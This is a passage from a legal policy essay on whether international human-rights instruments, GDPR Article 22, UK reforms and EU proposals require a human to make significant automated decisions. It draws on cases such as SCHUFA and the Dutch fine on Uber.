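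### The cost of a broad or a narrow reading

A broad reading of the clause soon makes compliance expensive. The Mondaq article describes hiring and gig work as involving thousands of decisions every day or even every hour. Suppose a delivery company assigns 5,000 orders an hour and treats each assignment as affecting a courier's quality of life because it affects her pay. At two minutes per assignment, the company would need about 167 reviewers working at once. It would more likely hire ten and give them seven seconds per assignment, so the decisions would in effect be solely automated. Those ten reviewers could instead have properly reviewed every decision to dismiss a courier.

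A narrow reading misses small decisions that add up. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of AI-driven price discrimination, which could make some groups consistently pay more. A household that pays 40 pence extra on each of 50 purchases a week loses £1,040 a year, though no single purchase has a significant effect. The ICO lists dynamic pricing among practices that may affect people's choices. It also says a system that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift can have significant effects, although pay may differ only slightly from one shift to the next.

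Having a person decide each price wouldn't solve this, because a reviewer looking at one purchase would see only 40 pence at stake. The harm comes from assigning the household to a higher-priced group, and a person could reasonably make that decision if it happens once and lasts for months. Where software regroups customers every hour, there is no single lasting decision for a person to make, so the household is best protected by people who oversee the whole pricing system and compare what different groups pay over a year.

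## What do international human-rights instruments require?

Human-rights law covers far more of the world than the British, Californian and Colorado rules, and it already protects life, privacy and reputation, which are close to the interests in the Montréal clause. But no global human-rights treaty expressly requires a person to make the final decision. Lawyers who think states have such a duty must derive it from older rights or rely on newer texts, most of which have less legal force.

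A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while a state that has only signed must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. Recommendations and declarations by international organisations record what governments have agreed they should do, but nobody can sue directly to enforce them. Reports by UN experts bind no one, though courts sometimes adopt their arguments. Nearly all of these texts mainly address states, so a company usually has duties only once a state passes a law that imposes them.

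### Rights that don't mention automation

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that binds more than 170 states, has no provision on automated decisions. The Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors the treaty and publishes interpretations called general comments. These aren't binding, but the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that the Committee's interpretations deserve great weight.

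Article 6 prohibits arbitrary deprivation of life. In *Thompson v. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines* (2000), the Committee considered a question close to that of automatic decisions, because the law made death the only possible sentence for murder. The Committee found this arbitrary, since no court could consider the defendant's personal circumstances or the details of the crime. The reasoning resembles the argument from individual justice. However, a human judge had pronounced the sentence, and the Committee objected to the judge's lack of discretion. Its view therefore counts against any decision-maker that can only apply a rule. It is much less clear whether it also counts against software that can weigh mitigating evidence.

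Article 6 can even support the use of automation, because it requires states to protect life as well as refrain from taking it. The international lawyer Yuval Shany (2025) points out in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* that one could read the rights to life and health as including access to AI systems that help save lives. A public hospital that rejected a more accurate triage system so that its doctors could keep deciding alone might have to defend that choice.

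Article 14 gives stronger support to people who want a human to decide. Anyone who faces a criminal charge, or a dispute over rights and obligations "in a suit at law", is entitled to a fair hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal". The Committee's general comment of 2007 counts disputes over social security benefits as suits at law, so the housing-benefit claimant should probably be able to challenge the refusal of her claim before a tribunal.

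The stronger reading is that the tribunal must consist of people, though this rests on inference. The drafters surely assumed it would. Article 9 gives anyone arrested on a criminal charge the right to appear promptly before "a judge or other officer", and the general comment treats impartiality partly as a judge's freedom from personal bias. A government could argue that software might have all the qualities Article 14 lists, since they are qualities of the tribunal and not of its members. But independence is the hardest of them for software to achieve, because a ministry that controls a system's settings also controls its rulings.

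Even on that reading, Article 14 regulates the court and not the agency, so software may refuse the claim in March and a judge may not see it until September. The article also gives little protection to Amina, the housing applicant whose husband had kept the rent money. She had no legal right to the tenancy, so the refusal did not determine any of her rights, unless she can argue that it was discriminatory.

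Article 17 protects reputation less than privacy. It prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence, but only "unlawful" attacks on honour and reputation. States must have laws against such attacks, and the Committee applies this duty to attacks by companies as well as officials. Daniel, whom the parcel company's software marked as a fraudster, could therefore expect national law to give him some remedy, but he could not rely on Article 17 to show that a person should have looked at the evidence before the company shared the mark.

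The Committee's 1988 general comment on privacy is stricter, requiring a legally designated authority to decide on each authorised interference case by case. This makes it hard to justify software that selects whole categories of people for surveillance. But the comment predates most such systems and doesn't specify that a person must make the decision.

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) directly addresses who should decide. The agency's member states adopted it at the General Conference on 23 November 2021. States apply it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's constitution requires them to submit recommendations to their national authorities, but those authorities do not have to act on them.

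In the UNESCO passage closest to the Montréal clause, "final human determination should apply" when a decision's impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or when the decision may involve life and death. The test is mainly whether someone can undo the harm, which gives different results from a test of how much the decision matters. A refused loan affects an applicant's quality of life, but it is fairly easy to reverse if another lender would approve her next week. Daniel's fraud mark may have caused him less trouble so far, but it is much harder to undo. The passage has no exception for urgent cases, although "should" leaves some room for one.

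A later paragraph is more permissive. It accepts that people may sometimes rely on AI for reasons of efficacy, but the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains theirs. Life-and-death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems "as a rule", which allows exceptions. A minister who deliberately automates all benefit refusals has, in a sense, made the human decision to cede control. So the paragraph protects people's power to choose whether to automate, but it gives much less protection to a claimant whose case no human reviews.

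UNESCO is firmer about responsibility, holding that an AI system can never take it over from humans. States should ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", so a company or an agency can be the responsible party.

Under the most practical provision, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff, in a company or public institution, who is "able to review and correct the decision". A complaints desk that can only repeat the system's output would not meet this requirement. The provision does not set a deadline for the review or suspend the decision in the meantime.

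### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). None of the convention's articles requires a human to make a decision.

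Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", but doesn't specify who must do the overseeing or at what stage. Under Article 14, affected people must get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and an effective way to complain to the competent authorities. This covers decisions by a caseworker who confirms a fraud flag as well as those by software that refuses a claim on its own. But states need to provide these remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them.

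Article 15 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires effective procedural guarantees for people whose enjoyment of human rights is significantly affected by an AI system, "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law". The convention's explanatory report gives human oversight as an example of such a guarantee, including human review of a decision before or after it takes effect. The report helps lawyers interpret the treaty but doesn't bind its parties, so a state that offered a different effective safeguard could plausibly claim to comply.

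The vagueness was partly a political choice. Shany reports that the drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights. Participants in the negotiations told him that the drafters dropped the idea because agreement on a list did not seem feasible.

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, which would include a contractor that screens benefit claims. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations, and Ukraine that it will take other measures, while the EU will rely on its 2024 AI Act. Parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

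The convention does not yet bind anyone. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty enters into force at least three months after it has five ratifications, three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four more ratifications had followed within days of 23 October, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

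Some African states have already accepted a more specific rule in the African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* reports that the convention entered into force in June 2023, after 15 states had joined it. Article 14 prohibits decisions that have legal effects or substantially affect someone if they are based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of that person. Its wording resembles the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, but it has no exception for people who consent. The Council of Europe's modernised data-protection convention, Convention 108+, and Article 22 of the GDPR contain related rules. None of the three rules specifies how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated.

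### What UN experts and officials recommend

In a 2021 report on privacy, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist. It also said that an AI assessment alone should not give police reasonable suspicion, because such predictions are probabilistic. That comes close to requiring a human judgment before a search or an arrest, though an officer could meet the standard by adding one weak reason to the system's prediction. In 2019, Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned that governments were using digital welfare systems to monitor and punish poor people.

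Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate a subject. Margaret Satterthwaite, the rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, devoted a 2025 report to AI in judicial systems and argued that AI must not replace human judges. Her report supports reading "tribunal" in Article 14 as a body of people, but a rapporteur's interpretation has less authority than a general comment, and even general comments don't bind states.

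The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, an expert body of the Council of Europe, took a similar position earlier, for courts only, in a non-binding ethical charter adopted in 2018. The charter's principle of user control says that judges should be able to review the data behind a result and depart from that result because of the features of a particular case. Parties should be able to object to AI processing and have a court hear their case directly. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's institutions, warned that "a signature is not oversight" in a later talk to the same body, *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*.

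Governments have been more cautious than their experts. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, a non-binding declaration, UN member states agreed to promote "robust human oversight" of AI. They did not mention a right to a human decision in that commitment.

### Shany's case for a new right

Shany thinks these texts leave a gap that a new human right should fill. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), he studied how lawmakers had justified new human rights and found three elements: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. He then checked whether the arguments for a right to a human decision follow the same pattern. Because this method is descriptive, it can help predict whether states will recognise the right, but it can't show that they ought to.

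Arguments for a right to a human decision include the moral claims of dignity and accountability, and the speed at which AI is spreading into new areas of life with uncertain effects. Political support is the weak point. In his article on digital rights, published in December 2023, Shany admitted that advocates of the right tend not to claim broad support across nations. But he thought it was "well on its way" to becoming a universal human right, because versions of it had appeared in Europe, Africa, China and several US states. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the idea, reports endorsements by governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population.

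That count overstates the agreement, because the endorsements cover three different things: a right to contest an AI decision before a human, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a complete exclusion of machines from certain decisions. A state can endorse the first without accepting the third. One of the American texts, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), was never binding, and Shany now describes it as abandoned. He also finds that most existing texts fall short of human rights in the strict sense, because they don't cover everyone, aren't binding, or let people waive the protection.

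A 2025 white paper proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven rights, one of which combines a right to a human decision with a right to human-to-human interaction. The right to a human decision would cover immigration status, welfare benefits, jobs, credit and medical treatment, as well as recommendations that officials routinely follow. It would not cover social media feeds or eligibility for sales promotions. The right to human-to-human interaction concerns sensitive relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or teacher and student.

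Shany thinks effective human oversight, or an accessible appeal to a person, could satisfy the right to a human decision, provided that people can meaningfully reconsider what the system decided. Neither would satisfy the Montréal clause. Shany wants organisations to respect, as far as possible, a person's choice to opt out or to challenge a decision before humans, and he thinks the GDPR's exceptions are too generous. If someone clearly prefers a machine, he thinks organisations should usually respect that too, with safeguards. But in criminal cases and life-and-death healthcare decisions, he thinks consent should not be enough to allow a decision to rely solely on an algorithm.

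States could limit the right by law where this is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Shany's examples are tax calculations and parking tickets, where people reasonably expect automation and can appeal against mistakes. He accepts that such expectations may also emerge over time, which is a problem because an agency that has automated benefit refusals for ten years could cite the public's resignation as a reason to continue.

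The main objection to a new right to a human decision is that existing rights already provide this protection. The Covenant guarantees an effective remedy for violations and, in Article 14, a fair hearing. Some participants in Shany's consultations preferred to let judges and scholars develop these rights gradually. Others fear "rights inflation", in which each new right weakens the existing ones. Another worry is that a government defending automated refusals could cite the campaign for a new right as evidence that current law does not require a human decision.

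Shany replies that existing rights protect people only in some settings. Fair-hearing rights mostly concern legal proceedings. The ban on degrading treatment might cover an especially humiliating automated process, but nobody has yet interpreted it as a right to be treated by humans. Extending existing rights to cover automation would also leave the choice to judges and experts, but he thinks representative bodies should make it.

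For the housing-benefit claimant, the objection is quite strong. She has a right to a hearing, and courts could do more for her by insisting on fast appeals and reasons she can use than by recognising a new right that an appeal would satisfy anyway. The objection is weaker for Amina, whose refusal by a private landlord may never reach a tribunal. But Shany's proposal wouldn't help her soon. The people he consulted thought a global treaty unlikely, so he recommends starting with a non-binding text and mostly sets aside binding duties for companies. He cites as a precedent the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which became binding treaty law only through the covenants of 1966.

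### Decision, review or oversight

The texts differ in how much they require of people, and the most demanding wording appears where the legal force is weakest.

| Text | Legal force in late 2026 | Human decision | Human review | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Binding on its parties | By inference, for courts | By a tribunal, for disputes over legal rights | Not mentioned |
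| UNESCO's recommendation | Voluntary | For life-and-death decisions and harm that is hard to reverse | For decisions affecting rights and freedoms | Yes |
| Framework Convention on AI | Not in force | No | One possible safeguard | Yes |
| Malabo Convention | Binding on its parties | Some human part in decisions that evaluate a person | Not the main rule | Not the main rule |
| Global Digital Compact | Non-binding | No | No | Yes |
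| Shany's proposed right | Academic proposal | If the person opts out, with limits | Often enough to comply | Sometimes enough, if people can reconsider the decision |

A state outside the Malabo Convention could therefore let software refuse the housing-benefit claim without clearly breaching any binding text in the table, as long as the claimant could appeal to a tribunal of human judges. Whether she can insist that a person read her file first depends mostly on data-protection law.

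## How do data-protection rules require a human in the decision?

In the European Union, the housing-benefit claimant would rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. It protects her from a refusal that software issues alone, but it doesn't always entitle her to a human decision. The agency can comply by having a caseworker take a meaningful part before the refusal takes effect, or it can let the software decide alone if the refusal fits one of three exceptions. Her protection therefore depends on how wide those exceptions are and how much the caseworker must do before the refusal stops counting as solely automated.

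### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. It does not cover a refusal that a caseworker has properly considered, even if the refusal is unfair.

The article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about what that meant. If people have to exercise the right, an organisation may automate until someone objects, which doesn't help a claimant who doesn't know that software refused her claim. If the article is a ban, the organisation must make sure an exception applies before it starts. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treated it as a ban in principle in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 and held that it applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

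An organisation may still let software decide alone in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the affected person.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The affected person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception matters most to businesses, and its scope depends on the word "necessary". In joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018, the EU's national data-protection authorities said that automation isn't necessary if the organisation has another effective way to reach the same goal that intrudes less on people. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may have no practical way to find suitable candidates unless software first removes the irrelevant ones.

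The housing association that refused Amina would have a much weaker case. If 60 people apply for a flat and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each application, the work takes ten hours, so the association would struggle to show that it needed software to refuse her.

Public bodies mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. A national parliament can pass a statute that lets software refuse housing benefit, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. Consent is of little use to a benefits agency because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and a claimant who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse.

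An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must at least offer the affected person human intervention, a chance to give her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must also contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 leaves their content to the legislature. The preamble, which isn't binding, recommends human intervention in these cases as well. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

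The safeguards may come too late for someone like Amina. Under the GDPR, an organisation has one month to respond when someone exercises her rights, and it can take two more months if the request is complex. By then the association may have let the flat to another tenant.

Article 22 also sets no standard for human decisions. Once a caseworker has taken a meaningful part, the article no longer applies, and the claimant loses its right to human intervention. She keeps her other GDPR rights, such as access to her data and the correction of errors, and she may have a right of appeal under benefits law. But someone refused by a tired caseworker after a short but meaningful look at the file has less protection under Article 22 than someone refused by software under the contract exception.

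### Rules that depend on the person's own views

Article 9(1)(a) of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data-protection treaty, gives everyone a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The right doesn't apply if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The treaty has no separate exception for contracts or consent.

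The treaty doesn't specify who must consider the person's views. When the Council of Europe adopted the text in 2018, readers could reasonably assume that only a person could do so. Software that reads free text might now take Amina's letter into account before refusing her, and the housing association could argue that it had complied with the article. The treaty's explanatory report weakens that argument a little, because it says that people must be able to put forward their views "in a meaningful manner" and to challenge inaccurate data before the organisation uses it. However, it doesn't say that a human must respond.

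The updated Convention 108 had not entered into force by 2025 because it was several short of the 38 ratifications it needs. The original, from 1981, binds more than 50 states but contains no rule on automated decisions.

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act is a similar binding rule. It bars decisions that have legal consequences for someone, or substantially affect them, if they rest solely on automated processing meant to build a profile of that person, for example of their creditworthiness, health or conduct. It allows such decisions in connection with a contract if the organisation grants the person's request, so a bank's software may approve a loan without further conditions. If the software refuses the loan, the bank must let the applicant make representations and tell her enough about the underlying logic to do so. Section 71 doesn't expressly require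 a person to consider what she says.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

An organisation can avoid Article 22 altogether by putting a person into the process, so it has an incentive to do this with as little effort as possible. The 2018 guidelines are meant to prevent this. Under them, an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a profile without any actual influence on the result. The involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

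The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test on 4 April 2023 in a claim by drivers in Britain and Portugal. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had investigated the signs and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. It concluded that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

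The ruling makes it much harder to satisfy the test with paperwork alone. A second signature is not evidence that either employee could recognise an innocent explanation, such as a detour around a closed road. The organisation also needs evidence about its reviewers, which drivers cannot obtain themselves.

The UK regulator's draft guidance of March 2026 is more detailed. The UK GDPR now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and the ICO lists five criteria for the person involved. The reviewer should:

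1. assess the decision at a point when the assessment can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria every time they make a decision about someone, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If an agency's software refuses 2,000 claims a week and a manager carefully checks 100 of them, the other 1,900 are solely automated decisions, even if she finds no errors in her sample.

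The person must also act before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO concludes that these decisions lack meaningful human involvement. The people who design a system don't count as meaningful human involvement either, because they finish their work long before the system deals with any particular customer. Clerks who only type in the data don't count either.

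These conditions come close to the Montréal idea of a final human decision, but one of the ICO's examples sets a fairly low standard. An employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has often been late, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement. But if the manager looks only at the clocking-in times, she has only the information the software used. She would have to ask the worker to learn, for example, that his bus route had been cut. The example would be stronger if the ICO had applied its fifth criterion and explained which facts the manager needed to consider.

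Employers often seem to overestimate what their staff contribute. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for a report on recruitment, which it published on the same day as the draft guidance. Many of the employers described their tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO found evidence that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in practice deciding which candidates to reject. These employers took part voluntarily, so they were probably no more careless than average. The concern isn't confined to Britain. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international network of data-protection authorities, adopted a resolution on meaningful human oversight in 2025.

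### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the person who formally decided worked for one company and the software belonged to another. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the result to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and, in outline, how such scores work, but kept the details of the calculation secret. The regional data-protection authority declined to act, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

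SCHUFA argued that it only prepared decisions and that its customers made them. The Wiesbaden court objected that SCHUFA would then owe the person it scored none of the duties attached to automated decisions, while the bank, which did make the decision, couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

The Court of Justice closed the gap on 7 December 2023 by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low.

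Therefore, if a bank employee refuses nearly everyone whose score is low, the decision that matters under the judgment is the one SCHUFA's software made earlier, even if she signs the refusal. The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 97 out of every 100 low-scoring applicants is surely covered, but one that refuses 70 and lends to the rest after looking at their payslips is harder to classify. The refusal rate alone can't settle the matter, because a careful loan officer would often agree with an accurate score.

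Unlike a bank, SCHUFA usually has no loan contract with the person it scores, so the contract exception is hard for it to use, and most people haven't given it their explicit consent. The remaining exception is for decisions authorised by law, and the Court of Justice left it to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German provision on scoring qualified.

The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If a shop cancels nearly every order from customers with a fraud mark like Daniel's, he could argue that the parcel company has already made the decision. He would still have to show that losing an order, or the option to pay in instalments, affects him significantly.

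### The Dutch fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. Toby Sterling of Reuters described it as the second-largest GDPR penalty yet, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers to the United States (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

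The case began in France, where the data-protection authority, the CNIL, received a complaint in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights organisation that represented more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Its decision covers events between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to increase the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. The authority also found that the systems had suspended drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently.

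According to the CNIL's summary, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It considered their effect significant because a driver with a blocked account can't take passengers and earns nothing from the platform. The finding goes further than the Amsterdam ruling. In that case, Uber's employees had taken part in the decisions, and the dispute was about how much they contributed.

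Uber called the fine disproportionate and announced an appeal. It told Reuters that its policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations. It said that only a few drivers were affected and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

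The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about law. The factual question is whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations, which the court may settle on appeal by examining Uber's records. For the temporary suspensions, Uber's main argument seems to be that they were short and that a person looked at the case before anything worse happened. But a later review wouldn't make the suspension itself a human decision, so the argument can succeed only if a short suspension has no significant effect. That is hard to accept for a driver who pays for a leased car every week and has no other work.

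The figure of 126 drivers also helps Uber less than it seems to, because it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone the systems suspended for suspected fraud. It is still relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, since the authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. Sterling notes that companies often get such fines reduced or overturned after years of appeals, so Uber may not end up paying the full amount.

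Even so, the penalty on Uber is about 5,500 times the maximum that the French regulator could impose on Facebook in 2017. The risk of a fine may now give organisations that automate decisions about people's income a stronger reason to employ reviewers than it did under the 1995 Directive.

### The United Kingdom permits what the EU restricts

Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have let British organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, without having to meet one of the three exceptions. The ICO, as quoted by Inside Privacy, described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

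The UK rules keep two restrictions on solely automated decisions. If a decision relies even partly on sensitive data, the organisation needs either explicit consent to the use of the data behind the decision, or both a substantial public interest and either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. For example, if the housing-benefit claimant also claims a disability supplement, the software has to process her health data, so the agency will need a law that allows it to refuse her automatically. The other restriction is that the legal basis for a solely automated decision can't be a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, such as preventing crime.

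For any other decision, the organisation must tell people about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards are the main protection in the UK. The EU has similar ones, but they apply only after the organisation has shown that an exception covers the decision.

The same test of human involvement therefore has different consequences in France and Britain. A lender whose reviewers merely click "confirm" may be breaking the law in France, where its decisions are solely automated and need an exception. In Britain, the lender may automate the decisions as long as it acknowledges doing so and provides the safeguards. It would go wrong if it described the decisions as human and omitted the safeguards, which is the problem the ICO found among employers.

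If Uber suspended a British driver in this way today, the lack of a human before the suspension would probably not be unlawful in itself. Whether the suspension was lawful would depend largely on what Uber told the driver and how quickly someone answered his objection. Even if he got his account back after a week, he would have lost that week's fares.

Article 22D also allows a minister to specify by regulations which cases do, or do not, count as having meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use this power to rule out reviewers who handle hundreds of cases an hour, or to declare that a quick confirmation is enough, and nothing in the statute indicates which is more likely.

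Sections 50A to 50D of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* set separate rules for the police, prisons and other criminal-justice bodies. The sections cover only decisions with an "adverse" legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect, such as a refusal of parole but not a decision to release a prisoner. Before these sections took effect, these bodies could make a significant decision by software alone only if a law required or authorised it. Now these bodies need such a law, or explicit consent, only for decisions that use sensitive data.

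In one situation, the criminal-justice rules require human review even if the person doesn't request it. A police force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, since telling a suspect about a decision could warn him. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, because the suspect may not know there is anything to challenge. Under the general rules, human review depends on a request, even though many people who receive an automated refusal never object to it, perhaps because they don't understand it or have given up.

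### The EU's plan to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would rewrite Article 22 to list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a "right not to be subject" to them. More importantly, the Commission wanted to make clear that, under the contract exception, a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could also have taken it.

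If a national bank receives 400 loan applications a day and a loan officer needs 12 minutes for each, the work takes 80 hours, or ten officers working eight-hour days. Under the 2018 guidelines, a customer could argue that ten officers are a realistic alternative, so automation isn't necessary. Under the Commission's wording, the bank wouldn't have to answer that argument. That wording is nearly the reverse of the Montréal clause, which requires a human decision when there is time for one.

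The Commission presented the change as a clarification, but the *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warned that it could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual contexts. A decision would still need to be necessary for the contract in some sense. But if an organisation no longer has to compare software with people, the word "necessary" would seem to exclude only automation that has little to do with the contract.

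The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe. The governments have changed their position on the proposal more than once. In February 2026, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* deleted the Commission's changes to Article 22. The German article *Datenschutz-Reform*, on the news site netzpolitik.org, described this as part of a wider rejection of the Commission's plans for the GDPR, but cautioned that the draft was only a first signal. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the subject.

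Within two months, the Council presidency put back an amendment to Article 22 of the GDPR after several governments asked for a text, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new version kept the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. The Commission's point about necessity remained only in recital 38, part of the preamble, under which a decision may count as necessary for a contract even if software isn't the only possible way to take it.

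The change is weaker in the preamble, but it could still do harm. A recital can't override an article, and a court could still decide that a particular lender had no need to automate. But "necessary" is vague, and judges regularly use recitals to interpret vague words. A bank's lawyers would cite recital 38 against the 2018 guidelines, which aren't binding either. Agence Europe, a Brussels news bulletin, reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* that a revised draft from May kept the emphasis on the individual's right.

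The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries by The Brussels Times and by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), list changes on research, cookies, sensitive data and the reporting of security incidents, but neither mentions automated decisions. This suggests that any change to Article 22 is modest and most likely follows the April compromise.

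The spring drafts are an imperfect guide to the October text, however. In April, the presidency also proposed dropping a provision that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. The provision returned in October as Article 88bis, according to *AI* (2026), an article by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that campaigned against the provision. The governments could also have revised recital 38 between April and October.

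The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 24 November 2026, and negotiations can't begin until it does. In March, EU heads of state and government called for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, but this one will almost certainly miss that deadline. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, a trade-press report that relies on noyb, describes most members of the centre-right European People's Party as inclined to loosen EU digital rules. Centre-left members want to keep the current rules, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. These positions concern the whole package, and most recent criticism has been of Article 88bis, so they are weak evidence of how Parliament would vote on automated decisions. For now, a lender in the EU that wants to refuse loans by software alone must still be ready to explain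 why its staff couldn't have decided instead.

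## Which laws reserve particular decisions for people?

A few laws require a person to make particular decisions, such as closing a courier's account or refusing to pay for an operation. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a bank can either give a person a meaningful part in its decisions or look for an exception that lets software decide alone.

### Platform workers

Article 10(5) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects the self-employed as well as employees, with no exception for contracts, consent or urgency. A person must decide even a one-day suspension, so Uber's defence that its automatic suspensions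 were short wouldn't help.

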